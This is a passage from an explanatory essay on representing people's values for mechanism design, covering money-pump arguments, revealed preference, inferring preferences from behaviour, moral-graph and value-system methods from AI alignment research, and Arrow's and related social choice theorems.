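Forms also become harder to interpret. In the school example, when school a's priority order was 1, 2, 3, deferred acceptance sent pupil 1 to b, pupil 2 to a and pupil 3 to c. Suppose pupil 2 can't compare a and b, and happens to write b first. She then gets b and displaces pupil 1, who ends up at her second choice. As long as pupil 2's list respects the comparisons she does make, no other list would have got her a school she definitely prefers. But pupil 1 has lost her favourite school because pupil 2 ranked b above a without preferring it, and nobody can see this from the form.

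The problem is worse for charges, because the pivotal rule requires a single net value for each neighbour. Suppose the first neighbour is sure that the park is worth at least 50 to him and at most 70, but has no view about the amounts in between. His net value could be anything from +20 to +40. Since the others' net values sum to −25, the total could be anything from −5 to +15, so his preferences don't determine whether the neighbours should build.

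The problem grows when a planner combines several people's values. Danan and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition, if society prefers whatever everyone prefers, each function in its set must be a weighted sum of functions taken from the individuals' sets. The planner therefore has to choose one of each person's functions as well as the weights. Suppose the student's brother, who will share her household, gives her law career a score of 3 and her original art career a score of 0. With equal weights, the totals are 13 for law and 5 for art under her first function, and 7 for law and 8 for art under her second.

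Danan and colleagues point out that a planner can face such a set either because people are unable to rank some options or because they have complete preferences that the planner has only partly identified. More data would help in the second case, but not with the student, who has already told the planner everything she thinks.

### Does anyone lose money by being undecided?

Some philosophers argue that reason requires completeness because people who violate it can be led into a loss. The argument adapts a familiar one for transitivity. Someone might find B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, but strictly prefer A to C. She should then be willing to swap A for B, B for C, and C plus a small payment for A. She ends up with A again but less money, and a trader could repeat the process.

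The version for completeness starts with the student in the better art career. She is offered law and accepts, since she does not prefer what she has. She is then offered the original, worse art career and accepts for the same reason. Her preferences permitted both trades, but she now has a career she ranks below the one she started with.

The argument is weakest in showing only that the student is permitted to make the losing trades. The person with cyclical preferences follows them into a loss, whereas the student could have refused either trade without going against any preference. She could also adopt a rule of never accepting something worse than an option she has already given up. She would then take law but refuse the original art career. Johan Gustafsson, who defends the money-pump argument for completeness, objects that such rules make a rational choice depend on the past. Two people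 with identical preferences and options would have to choose differently because one of them once had a better studio. But many people think that what they have already given up is a good reason to choose differently, so the objection mainly persuades those who already accept that only the future matters.

She could instead pick a function from her set and act on it consistently. If she used the average of her two functions, the better art career would score 7.5 and law 7, so she would decline the first trade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in accepting a weaker requirement, that preferences may have gaps as long as they can be filled without breaking the other rules, as the student's can. Acting consistently would protect her from the trader, but it wouldn't show that she had discovered how much security is worth to her.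 The money pump gives someone who trades the same goods every day a good practical reason to settle on a ranking. It is a much weaker reason when choosing a career or school, because people make those choices rarely and nobody offers them a sequence of swaps.

### From choices to values

Paul Samuelson and other economists hoped to avoid such questions by defining preference through choice. Amartya Sen objected in 1973 that people's choices also depend on their beliefs and on rules they accept, so we cannot infer a person's welfare or values directly from their choices. In one of his later examples, a guest sees a single apple left in the fruit basket and politely takes nothing, though he would have taken an apple if there had been two. He breaks the usual consistency conditions on choice, because adding an apple changes how he ranks an apple against nothing. Yet he is not confused, and he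 still likes apples. A theorist can restore consistency by describing the option as "taking the last apple", but if theorists may redescribe options freely, no behaviour could count against the theory.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites recent work that defends revealed preference for empirical economics, where the aim is to predict choices. A mechanism designer can predict bids in the same way, but the example of the two wealthy people showed the danger of judging the result by the same numbers.

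That danger is greatest when people have adjusted their wants to poor circumstances. Jon Elster named the problem after the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, and Sen and Martha Nussbaum have stressed that deprived people can learn to want little. A family that has never seen a child from its street admitted to a good school may stop wanting a place there and honestly rank it last. Its preferences may satisfy every axiom, and a strategy-proof rule will elicit them and act on them. But not every adjustment is a distortion, since giving up a hopeless ambition can be wise. Elster distinguishes preferences that change without a person's awareness from those she deliberately reshapes. An outsider can rarely tell which has happened, and the utility function looks the same in both cases.

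Choices are also a poor record of values because they depend on how the options are framed. In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to allow for framing while keeping choice as the standard of welfare. On their criterion, *x* is unambiguously better than *y* for a person only if he never chooses *y* when *x* is available, under any frame the analyst accepts as relevant. Suppose an employee can save 0, 3 or 6 per cent of his pay. He saves 6 per cent when that is the default and 3 per cent under either of the other defaults. Saving 3 or 6 per cent is then better than saving nothing, because he never chooses 0, but neither is unambiguously better than the other. This leaves gaps in the ranking much like the student's, and the more framing affects people's choices, the less a designer can learn from the criterion.

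Bernheim and Rangel therefore let the analyst discard choices made under a bad frame, for instance when the person misread the form. This fills some gaps, but someone has to decide what counts as a mistake and what counts as a mere frame, and the analyst cannot settle either question from the choices alone. The default rate is plausibly a mere frame, while the number of apples left in the basket plausibly is not.

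In 2016, Robert Sugden, Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux accused behavioural economists of treating a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell, and of trying to recover that agent's "purified" preferences. A diner might take cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Even with full information and faultless logic, he may still feel more like eating whatever is in front of him, and he can't determine by reasoning alone which feeling is the error. Sugden would judge institutions by the opportunities they give people, whether or not those people choose consistently.

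The criticism is right about the diner, because there is no correction the diner would readily endorse, but it goes too far as a general rule. Purification works where the person would endorse the correction. If a parent ranks the wrong school because two schools have similar names, she'll agree as soon as someone points out the mistake, and correcting the form requires no theory of an inner agent.

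### Separating what people want from how they err

One might hope that enough observation would settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it cannot. They divide a person into a reward function *R*, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour *π*, so that *p*(*R*) = *π*. The planner includes all of the person's skill and all of his biases. An observer who knows the whole of *π* still has to work out both *p* and *R*, and any reward function at all fits the behaviour if one chooses the planner to match. Suppose that the diner always takes the nearest dish. Three accounts fit him perfectly:

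- He wants nothing in particular, and takes the nearest dish by reflex.
- He wants the nearest dish, and always does what he most wants.
- He wants to avoid the nearest dish, and always does what he least wants.

Watching the diner eat more lunches won't show which of the three accounts is right, because they all predict the same behaviour. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up, contrasts this with scientific theories that make identical predictions, where the choice of theory makes no practical difference. The choice between accounts of the diner's preferences matters a great deal to someone planning his lunch.

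When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and find that this doesn't help either. Given the behaviour, a very short program generates each of the three accounts above. The third account is the second with both the wants and the planner reversed. Such a reversal takes hardly any extra code, so even a sensible account of someone's values is about as simple as its exact opposite.

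These proofs reasonably assume a programming language in which such operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible account is more complicated than the silly ones, but they offer evidence. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's errors would have to specify each such effect separately. Judgements of rationality also vary between people and cultures, which suggests that the sensible account contains information not present in the behaviour.

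Asking people what they want does not solve the problem, because an answer is also behaviour. Even the pivotal rule measures people's values only if they decide as the theory assumes. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions. They see "no reason for despair", because people routinely judge what others want and when others are mistaken. These judgements often agree, so people must already share some assumptions of this kind. The practical question for a designer is how few of these assumptions are enough.

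*Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) shows how much one can recover once the assumptions are in place. Participants repeatedly chose between two ways of paying themselves and another player, with every payment between 1 and 5. Someone who chooses 3 each over 5 for herself and 1 for the other player may care about the other player's payment, or she may dislike being ahead. A choice between 3 each and 3 for herself with 5 for the other player helps to separate these motives, because a generous person would give the other player 5, while someone who simply dislikes unequal shares would choose 3 each. The researchers covered many such contrasts by drawing the payments at random.

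They compared 526 utility functions and chose one with seven parameters. Four are weights for one's own payment, the other person's payment, being behind and being ahead, and three are exponents that let larger amounts count more or less than proportionally. Most participants gave some positive weight to a stranger's payment, but about nine times as much to their own. They disliked being ahead more than being behind, whereas people predicting others' choices expected the opposite. In simulations with artificial players, the correlation between the players' true generosity and the model's estimate reached 0.886 after 24 rounds. That is good evidence that the fitting method works, but the artificial players were built to follow the model's assumptions.

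The assumptions do exactly the work that Armstrong and Mindermann say observation cannot do. Stanley and colleagues suppose that the probability of choosing option A over option B is

*e*^(*U*(A)/*τ*) / (*e*^(*U*(A)/*τ*) + *e*^(*U*(B)/*τ*)),

where *U* is the chooser's utility and *τ* measures how random her choices are. Only the ratio *U*/*τ* matters, so reversing the signs of both *U* and *τ* leaves every predicted choice unchanged. A generous person who tends to do what she wants therefore looks exactly like a spiteful person who tends to do the opposite. The model excludes the second by requiring *τ* to be positive. No sensible person would object to that, but it is a premise about what people are like, and the experiment could not have tested it.

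Other assumptions are less safe outside the laboratory. Before seeing any choices, the researchers assume that people's motives follow a bell-shaped distribution, which matters most when there are few choices to learn from. They also include only motives about who ends up with what, and deliberately leave out reputation, reciprocity and social norms. If a participant shares because she thinks a decent person would, the model can only represent this as generosity or as a dislike of being ahead. A designer who used the weights estimated for her to predict her vote on a tax might be badly wrong.

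### Where a utility function is enough

A utility function works well when the options are similar, the participants know them, and the designer mainly needs to predict what people will do. A telecoms company bidding for radio licences is close to the ideal case. It has professional advisers, values licences largely for the profit they will bring, and can express that value in money with little loss. For assigning cadets or pupils, a ranking is usually enough, and it is safer than a number because it demands less of people who have not worked out how strongly they feel. Where people are undecided, or the designer has only partial evidence, a planner can still use the set of utility functions to identify proposals that are worse on every reasonable weighing, and reject them with some confidence.

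It works much less well as a measure of how good a policy is for people whose wants reflect what they have been allowed to expect, or whose choices change with the layout of a form. It is also a poor guide to large, unfamiliar choices, where a person may have no settled preference until asked for one, and to policies that will change what people want.

Even a good utility function omits the reasons for a preference. Two cadets may have identical utility functions over the branches on offer, though one wants aviation because she hopes to fly wounded soldiers to hospital and the other because her brother is a pilot. If the Army moved its medical flights to another branch, the first cadet would probably want to change her ranking and the second would not, but the Army could not have learnt this from their utility functions.

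## Can richer accounts of value be made precise enough to design with?

To predict how the two cadets would respond if the medical flights moved, the Army would need to record their reasons as well as their rankings. Much of the recent work on how to do this comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to people's values. Like mechanism designers, engineers in that field must state formally what people value before they can build anything that responds to it.

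### The case against relying on preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise a cluster of views that they call preferentism and state as four theses:

- People behave, approximately, as if they were maximising a utility function that represents their preferences.
- Rational agency consists in maximising expected utility, and engineers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
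- An AI system is aligned with one person if it does as much as it can to satisfy that person's preferences.
- An AI system is aligned with several people if it does as much as it can to satisfy their combined preferences.

They criticise all four. People depart from maximising utility in systematic ways, whereas the usual models in machine learning allow only for random mistakes, as Stanley and colleagues' model of sharing did. People also construct their preferences from reasons and values, which a model that starts with preferences leaves out. An agent can be rational without having a utility function, and expected utility theory does not distinguish decent preferences from vile ones. If a person's preferences change over time or conflict between contexts, it is unclear which ones to aim for. Combining many people's preferences gives them reasons to misreport, is too hard to compute, and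 may not reflect anyone's welfare.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its social role, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on those standards. The idea extends easily to institutions. A good admissions officer applies the published priorities and refuses bribes, whatever individual parents prefer.

A mechanism designer still faces the difficulty, though, because somebody has to decide who has a stake, and those people need a procedure for reaching agreement. A procedure that turns people's statements into an agreed standard is itself a mechanism, and its designer needs to know what the participants value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a broad review and research agenda, and do not claim a decisive argument for any one thesis.

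Their claim that preferentism is the dominant practice is better supported. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 87 per cent used utility maximisation, openly or implicitly, 82 per cent treated preferences as a stand-in for values, and 79 per cent neither defined nor described "values".

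The sample exaggerates the first two figures. Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers, mostly about training AI systems on people's comparisons of their outputs, and drew the rest from papers published up to 2024 that cite them. Such papers will usually rely on preferences, and Smart and colleagues call the 87 per cent unsurprising because the training method involves maximising a score. The figure for undefined values is more informative, since researchers using the method could still define the values they mean. Smart and colleagues also report that only 3 per cent of the papers describe values in their social context, but two annotators of the same paper agreed on that question only 53 per cent of the time. They recommend borrowing from anthropology and psychology, although other researchers doubt that the social sciences are ready to supply what designers need.

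### Thick models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) set out what might replace preferences. Full-stack alignment means aligning AI systems and the institutions around them at the same time, because a person's values can get lost as they pass through layers of institutions. For example, a person wants meaningful connection with friends, but the platform counts her as a daily active user, advertisers count the ads she sees, and investors look at quarterly revenue.

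Edelman and colleagues call their alternative a thick model of value. Philosophers call a concept such as "cruel" thick because it describes as well as evaluates, whereas "bad" only evaluates. A thick model limits what can count as a value and represents how values relate to one another and why people hold them, but it leaves open which values anyone should have. Edelman and colleagues compare it to a grammar, which determines what counts as a sentence but not what people say.

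Preference orderings leave out people's reasons, as the two cadets' orderings did, and the loss is greater when groups disagree. If one group ranks free speech above moderating harmful posts and another ranks it below, the two orderings look like a difference in taste, even though each group could give reasons and might change its mind after hearing the other's.

Free text, such as the written principles that some companies use to train AI systems, can include reasons, but nothing fixes what the words imply. Suppose a chatbot is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The chatbot could supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts and let the student work out the answers. All three responses are compatible with the instruction. People can also write anything in a text box. One public exercise in writing principles for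 a chatbot produced the statement that the AI should be fun.

Edelman and colleagues describe four ways to add structure. A designer can restrict the form of a value, for instance by counting only considerations that people regard as part of living well, which would exclude getting rich as a means to something else. A designer can also count a norm only if a community practises it, or test its fitness, for instance by checking whether people who have to live together could justify it to one another. Finally, a new value can qualify by improving on an old one. For example, if honesty and tact conflict, respect for the listener may explain when each should give way.

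Their main worked example is the moral graph, a method of collecting values by interview that three of them had tried out in 2024. They apply the general idea to five areas, which are at very different stages:

| Area | Aim | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Value-stewardship assistants | Help users tell lasting values from passing wants | A prototype for eliciting values; whether these can reliably guide an assistant is an open question |
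| Normatively competent agents | Learn social norms and adapt them sensibly | Working formalisms, including games in which an agent infers a norm from group behaviour that individual wants do not explain |
| Win-win negotiation | Let AI negotiators make commitments based on values | A proposal; nobody has yet formalised the commitments |
| Meaning-preserving economy | Pay suppliers for what they add to customers' lives | A proposal, which needs a measure of flourishing |
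| Democratic regulation at AI speed | Let AI representatives respond quickly on the public's behalf | A prototype for collecting public values; the representatives are a proposal |

Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Their economic proposal is the closest to mechanism design. An intermediary would bargain for thousands of consumers and could, for example, pay a fitness company according to its members' lasting vitality instead of their subscriptions. But a company paid according to a measure of vitality has a reason to improve the measure by any means available. Edelman and colleagues list resistance to such manipulation among the open questions, and a mechanism designer would have to resolve it before any contract was signed.

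### From interviews to a moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, went furthest in turning a philosophical account of value into a procedure that people can complete. They took from the philosopher Charles Taylor the idea that values are criteria people use in choosing, excluding those that are merely instrumental. The procedure has five steps:

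1. A participant picks one of three questions that someone might put to a chatbot. A Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what to do, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework, or someone asks which weapons the rioters of 6 January used. GPT-4, a language model, interviews the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its reply.
2. If the participant answers with a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 asks what good the rule protects, when she has lived by it, or whom she admires for doing so. It then asks what she, or that person, pays attention to in such a choice. The answers are her attentional policies.
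3. GPT-4 checks which of these policies she regards as part of living well. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might check whether it is open and whether it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, and only the second would count. A value is a set of such policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice. GPT-4 writes it on a card, which the participant can edit.
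4. GPT-4 writes stories in which a fictional person moves from living by one card to living by another. Each participant reads three stories and answers whether the person became wiser, with "yes", "no" or "not sure".
5. If a majority say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the one value to the other and label it with the context in which it holds.

"Wiser" has a definition too. A person considers value *a* wiser than value *b* in a context if she no longer needs *b* there once she has learned to choose by *a*. This may be because *a* clarifies what was important about *b* or balances *b* against other things that matter.

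The cards are more specific than one-word values. Three cards might all be called honesty, but one directs attention to the strength of the evidence, another to how the listener might misunderstand, and a third to whether the words feel true to the speaker. The interviews can also bring opponents closer together. Some participants who first wanted the chatbot to tell the girl what the Bible says ended with a card about helping her find trusted mentors with more life experience.

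Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, to find the leading value in each context. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from other high-scoring values. So if some participants judge A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, D gains from both judgements.

They tried this on 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants typically took 15 minutes, and 97 per cent arrived at a card. Merging the duplicates left 85 values, joined by 100 arrows with only one small cycle. About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented. The same share thought their own value's place in the graph was fair, after seeing one neighbouring value that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise.

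Those approval levels are impressive for a process that dealt with abortion, but they are weak evidence that its judgements of wisdom are sound. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Researchers could test this by giving half the participants a story that moves between the same two cards in the opposite direction.

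Klingefjord and colleagues also conclude that the cards generalise well. When participants chose cards that would be wise to apply to their own question, they picked 38.2 per cent of the cards from that question and 38.3 per cent of those from the other two. But a card that suits abortion, homework and rioters' weapons equally well may be vague, which is the researchers' own criticism of written principles. The software also chose which cards to show by their closeness to each participant's concerns, which would tend to even out the figures.

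They also hoped that values informed by relevant experience would rank highly without anyone having to appoint experts. On the abortion question, the most common card among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion was "Informed Autonomy". As more judgements came in, this card rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one card on one question.

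In 2024 the team had not yet tested a model trained on a moral graph, but was preparing to train one on a larger graph. All three members later co-wrote "Full-Stack Alignment" (December 2025), which still uses the original trial as its worked example. Edelman and colleagues leave open whether the method can work for larger and more diverse populations, and whether AI systems that follow the resulting values will behave in ways users endorse.

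### Scoring norms by the states they lead to

A group of computer scientists around Carles Sierra, Nardine Osman, Pablo Noriega and Mark d'Inverno has taken a more mathematical approach. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) calls the field value awareness engineering and says its central claim is that software agents must be able to reason with and about values.

Sierra, Osman, Noriega and two colleagues published a basic version of the formalism in 2021. They treat the world as a set of states and a norm as something that changes which paths people can take from one state to another. For each value *v*, a function Prf*ᵥ*(*s*, *s*′) gives a number between −1 and 1 for how much better or worse state *s*′ is than state *s* with respect to that value. The alignment of a norm *N* with *v* is the average of these numbers:

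Algn(*N*, *v*) = (1/*T*) Σ Prf*ᵥ*(*s*, *s*′),

where the sum runs over all *T* steps on all the paths that are possible under the norm. If there are too many paths to list, a simulation can draw a sample.

The neighbours' park gives a small example. Under a norm of equal shares, they build the park and pay 30 each. Under a norm of proportional shares, they build only if their reported values add up to at least the cost of 90, and each pays in proportion to the value they report. Let "mutual benefit" be the number of neighbours who gain minus the number who lose, divided by three. Let "total benefit" be the group's net gain divided by 15, its maximum. Suppose that in a simulation the neighbours report honestly one time in four, and otherwise understate their values so much that the park isn't built.

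| Norm | Mutual benefit | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | −0.33 | 1 |
| Proportional shares | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Equal shares leave one neighbour better off and two worse off, while proportional shares benefit all three whenever the reports are honest. A designer who gives mutual benefit a weight above 9/16, and total benefit the rest, should choose proportional shares. But the scores depend as much on the forecast of behaviour as on the values, and the formalism does not provide the theory of how people decide that this forecast requires. If everyone reported honestly, for example, proportional shares would win on mutual benefit and tie on total benefit.

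*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes several related approaches. Montes and colleagues score norms by the final outcomes they permit. Serramia and colleagues search for the set of norms that best fits an ordered list of values. This is very close to mechanism design, with the list in place of the social choice function.

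These methods all need someone to supply the scores and weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues try to learn them from data instead. They use the term "grounding" for the functions that measure how far an option promotes each value. They define a person's "value system" as her overall ranking of the options, which they assume comes from a weighted sum of those measures.

Their example is a driver who chooses between a short route through a congested city centre and a slightly slower one by motorway. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency, based on travel time, and −2.0 for sustainability, based on fuel. The motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If the driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the totals are −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the motorway, so she takes the motorway even though it scores worse on efficiency.

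Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that such results depend on the units. Measuring time in units half as long would double both efficiency scores and change the totals to −9.2 and −9.6, so the same driver would go through the city. Saying that efficiency is "twice as important" therefore means nothing until someone decides how much time is equivalent to how much fuel.

In the first stage of the method, people who know the field compare pairs of options on one value at a time and state how much better one is. A neural network learns from these comparisons to score options on each value. In the second stage, another algorithm infers from a person's actions how much weight she gives each value. In a simulated fire, where the agents weighed professional practice against saving lives at all costs, the method recovered every weight to within about 0.002.

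The algorithm did less well with simulated drivers on a road network based on Shanghai's. One driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency. The algorithm estimated these weights as 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447, yet its estimates reproduced the driver's routes almost perfectly. Fast roads also save fuel, so the routes were not enough to determine whether the driver cared about efficiency or sustainability. This is a milder form of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann found. If cleaner engines weakened the link between travel time and fuel use, the true and learned weights could predict different routes.

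*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to whole societies. The method learns one grounding for everyone and a separate set of weights for each cluster of people with similar preferences. Its tests also used synthetic environments.

A shared grounding makes the mathematics much easier, but it assumes away much of what people argue about. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that fairness can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work. Parents in Boston who disagreed about fair admissions differed over what "fair" meant, not only over how much weight to give it.

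### Theorems about values

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved exactly which preferences a utility function can represent and how far that function is unique. The results for learned value systems are more limited. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that, with enough exact and connected comparisons, a perfectly fitted score matches the true one on the options compared, apart from an added constant. If the true score is a weighted sum of *p* measurable features, comparisons among *p* + 1 well-chosen options are enough to determine it. These results can be used to find a person's weights if she has them, but not to test whether she has them.

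A theorem that the economist Gérard Debreu published in 1960 gives conditions under which a sum of separate scores can represent someone's ranking of options. It applies if the ranking is continuous, the options differ in at least three respects that matter to her, and the way she trades off some respects never depends on the levels of the others. Thick values seem likely to violate the last condition, in which case the theorem doesn't cover the structure that makes a model of value thick. Edelman and colleagues give the example of integrity, which requires both honesty and courage. If courage is worth little in a dishonest person, its value depends on the level of honesty, and adding up separate scores will give the wrong answer.

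A weighted sum of values is also a utility function, with labels on its parts. Smart and colleagues would presumably have counted it among their 87 per cent. But the labels make it more useful than a plain ranking to a designer who has to anticipate changed circumstances, and they don't require a new theory of rationality. For example, if the Army's model scored each branch separately for medical work and for family ties, it could predict that moving the medical flights would affect the first cadet but not the second.

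The moral graph has less theory behind it. Using PageRank this way assumes that "wiser than" is transitive, but Klingefjord and colleagues have evidence only for direct comparisons. Their only suggestions for handling cycles are separate models for different people or a vote. Edelman and colleagues list the formal properties of such methods of combining values as an open question.

### Who chooses the structure, and who can exploit it

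In practice, Edelman and colleagues' grammar rules out some values, although they say it leaves people free to hold any they like. The interview treats "abortion is murder" as a slogan and is designed to find the personal value underneath. Some participants may well have picked up the phrase without much thought, but a person can also believe, after long reflection, that killing is wrong and that there is nothing more to say. She will leave with a card about mentors or compassion, and the graph won't include her actual view.

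The evidence here partly favours the researchers. Participants whose opening messages sounded ideological were about as likely as the others to say that the process had captured what they cared about. Edelman and colleagues can also reply that preferences are no more neutral, because nobody can ask about every possible pair of options, and anyone who elicits preferences must first decide which comparisons are worth asking about. That is a good reason to state one's assumptions openly, as the definition of a values card does, but it doesn't show that a designer is entitled to impose that definition on a public that never chose it.

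Manipulation is a more immediate problem for institutions, because people lie when something is at stake. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that values cards are hard to fake, since only someone who has lived by a value knows what it leads a person to notice. That may have been plausible for people answering on their own, but it is much less so when any of them can ask a chatbot to write a convincing card. The researchers claim robustness only for well-meaning participants and leave malicious ones to later work.

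A participant can influence the graph even if her card is accurate. If she wants her own value to guide the chatbot, her best strategy is to say yes to every story that ends with her card and no to every story that starts from it, whatever she really thinks about who became wiser. An organised group could do the same on a larger scale, and the process has no charge like the pivotal rule's to discourage them.

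The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem about rankings limits what any repair could achieve without payments or chance. The limit still applies when the reports are described as judgements of wisdom, as long as participants care which value wins.

A designer can weaken the temptation by keeping the interviews separate from the decision. Boston's officials could have asked families what they pay attention to in a school. They might have learnt that many avoided one school because the walk there was dangerous, and could then have provided a bus before asking for rankings. Families would still have some reason to exaggerate the danger, but none would win a place because of what its card said. The assignment could still use a strategy-proof rule.

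## Can the good of a society be defined from the values of its members?

Boston's officials could learn from interviews what each family cares about, but they would still have to combine the answers into a judgement about what is best for the city. Social choice theory studies how to combine the rankings, utilities or judgements of individuals into a ranking or decision for the whole group. Its results matter to mechanism designers because the social choice function they start from is a rule for doing this.

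Majority voting is an appealing rule for choosing between two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that accepts every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and always responds in the right direction when someone changes sides. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, maximising total utility requires weighting each vote by how much the voter has at stake. For the neighbours' park, the weights would be 40 in favour and 25 against.

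### A cycle among three neighbours

Suppose the neighbours could use their land for a park, a pool or a workshop.

| Neighbour | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Park | Pool | Workshop |
| Second | Pool | Workshop | Park |
| Third | Workshop | Park | Pool |

The park beats the pool, the pool beats the workshop, and the workshop beats the park, each by two votes to one. If the neighbours vote on two options and then vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the outcome. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785. If every combination of rankings were equally likely, such cycles would be probable in large electorates, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer.

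Kenneth Arrow, while still a graduate student, asked whether any other procedure would do better. He wrote down conditions that a good procedure might have to meet and asked which procedures met them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives them in what is now their standard form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
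- Social ordering: the rule always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- Weak Pareto principle: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences the group's ranking always follows, whatever the others prefer.

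Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no rule meets all five.

The neighbours' cycle is the key to one proof. Call a set of people decisive if the group's ranking always agrees with them when they all prefer one option to another. By the Pareto principle, the set of everyone is decisive. Now take any decisive set with at least two members and split it in two. Let the first part rank the options as the first neighbour does, the second part as the second neighbour does, and anyone outside the set as the third neighbour does. Everyone in the decisive set prefers the pool to the workshop, so the group does too. There are then two possibilities:

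1. The group ranks the park above the workshop. Only the first part has that preference, so it has prevailed against everyone else.
2. The group ranks the workshop at least as high as the park. Since the pool is above the workshop, the pool must also be above the park. Only the second part has that preference, so it has prevailed against everyone else.

A set that prevails in this way on one pair of options prevails on every pair. Suppose the first part prevailed on the park against the workshop. Suppose also that its members now rank the park first, the workshop second and the pool third, while everyone else puts the workshop first and the other two in any order. The group still ranks the park above the workshop, and the workshop above the pool because everybody does, so it must rank the park above the pool. By independence, opinions about the workshop cannot affect this, so the first part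 prevails on the park against the pool whatever anyone else thinks. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs. Every decisive set of two or more people therefore contains a smaller decisive set, and repeated splitting eventually leaves one person, who is a dictator.

A person who ranks careers by several values, or policies by several moral theories, faces the same difficulty if analogous conditions apply, because the proof does not require the rankings to belong to different people.

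### Which condition to give up

Majority voting satisfies every condition except social ordering. Relaxing that condition a little, so that the group's indifference need not be transitive, doesn't help much. Allan Gibbard showed that the rules this allows are oligarchies, in which each member of some privileged set can veto any strict preference of the group.

Giving up unrestricted domain is more useful. If the neighbours were only choosing how much to spend on the park, each might have an ideal amount and like other amounts less the further those amounts were from it. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of such people never produces a cycle, and that the middle person's ideal wins. Group discussion may move preferences towards this pattern. Experiments in which people ranked options before and after a discussion are consistent with this, but the evidence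 is still limited.

Most voting rules for three or more options violate independence. In the Borda count, a voter ranking four options gives them four, three, two and one points in order. Suppose one voter ranks them A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. Then B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom of his list, B falls to 9 points and A wins, although nobody has changed their mind about which of A and B is better. Jean-Charles de Borda is said to have replied to critics that his scheme was for honest people, but a voter who misreports his ranking can use this flaw to help his favourite win.

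Independence is harder to defend than it sounds. In the 2000 US presidential election, it would have ruled out using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to rank George W. Bush against Al Gore, although Nader was on the ballot. The best argument for it is that rules that violate it tend to reward voters for misreporting their preferences.

Researchers have recently pointed out that training an AI system on many people's judgements raises the same problem. A training method that gives each possible answer a single score ranks the answers, so when the judges' majority preferences form a cycle, it must overrule at least one of them, even if the engineers haven't considered which.

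### Honest voting and private choices

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem is the counterpart of Arrow's theorem for choosing a single winner. When there are three or more possible winners and people may rank them in any order, only a dictatorship is strategy-proof.

The designs in earlier sections escape by assuming limits on what people want. School assignment assumes that a pupil cares only about her own school, which rules out most possible rankings of whole assignments, and the pivotal rule assumes that everybody prefers paying less to paying more. Spending decisions of the kind Black studied also escape. If the group adopts the middle person's ideal, someone who wants to spend more than that can change the result only by pretending to want less than the middle amount, which lowers spending.

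Where no such restriction is reasonable, a designer has to tolerate some manipulation. This may be acceptable, since a Nader supporter who voted for Gore to keep Bush out was still supporting a candidate he preferred to Bush. For some rules, finding a profitable lie is also computationally hard in the worst case, but this gives little protection if ordinary cases are easy.

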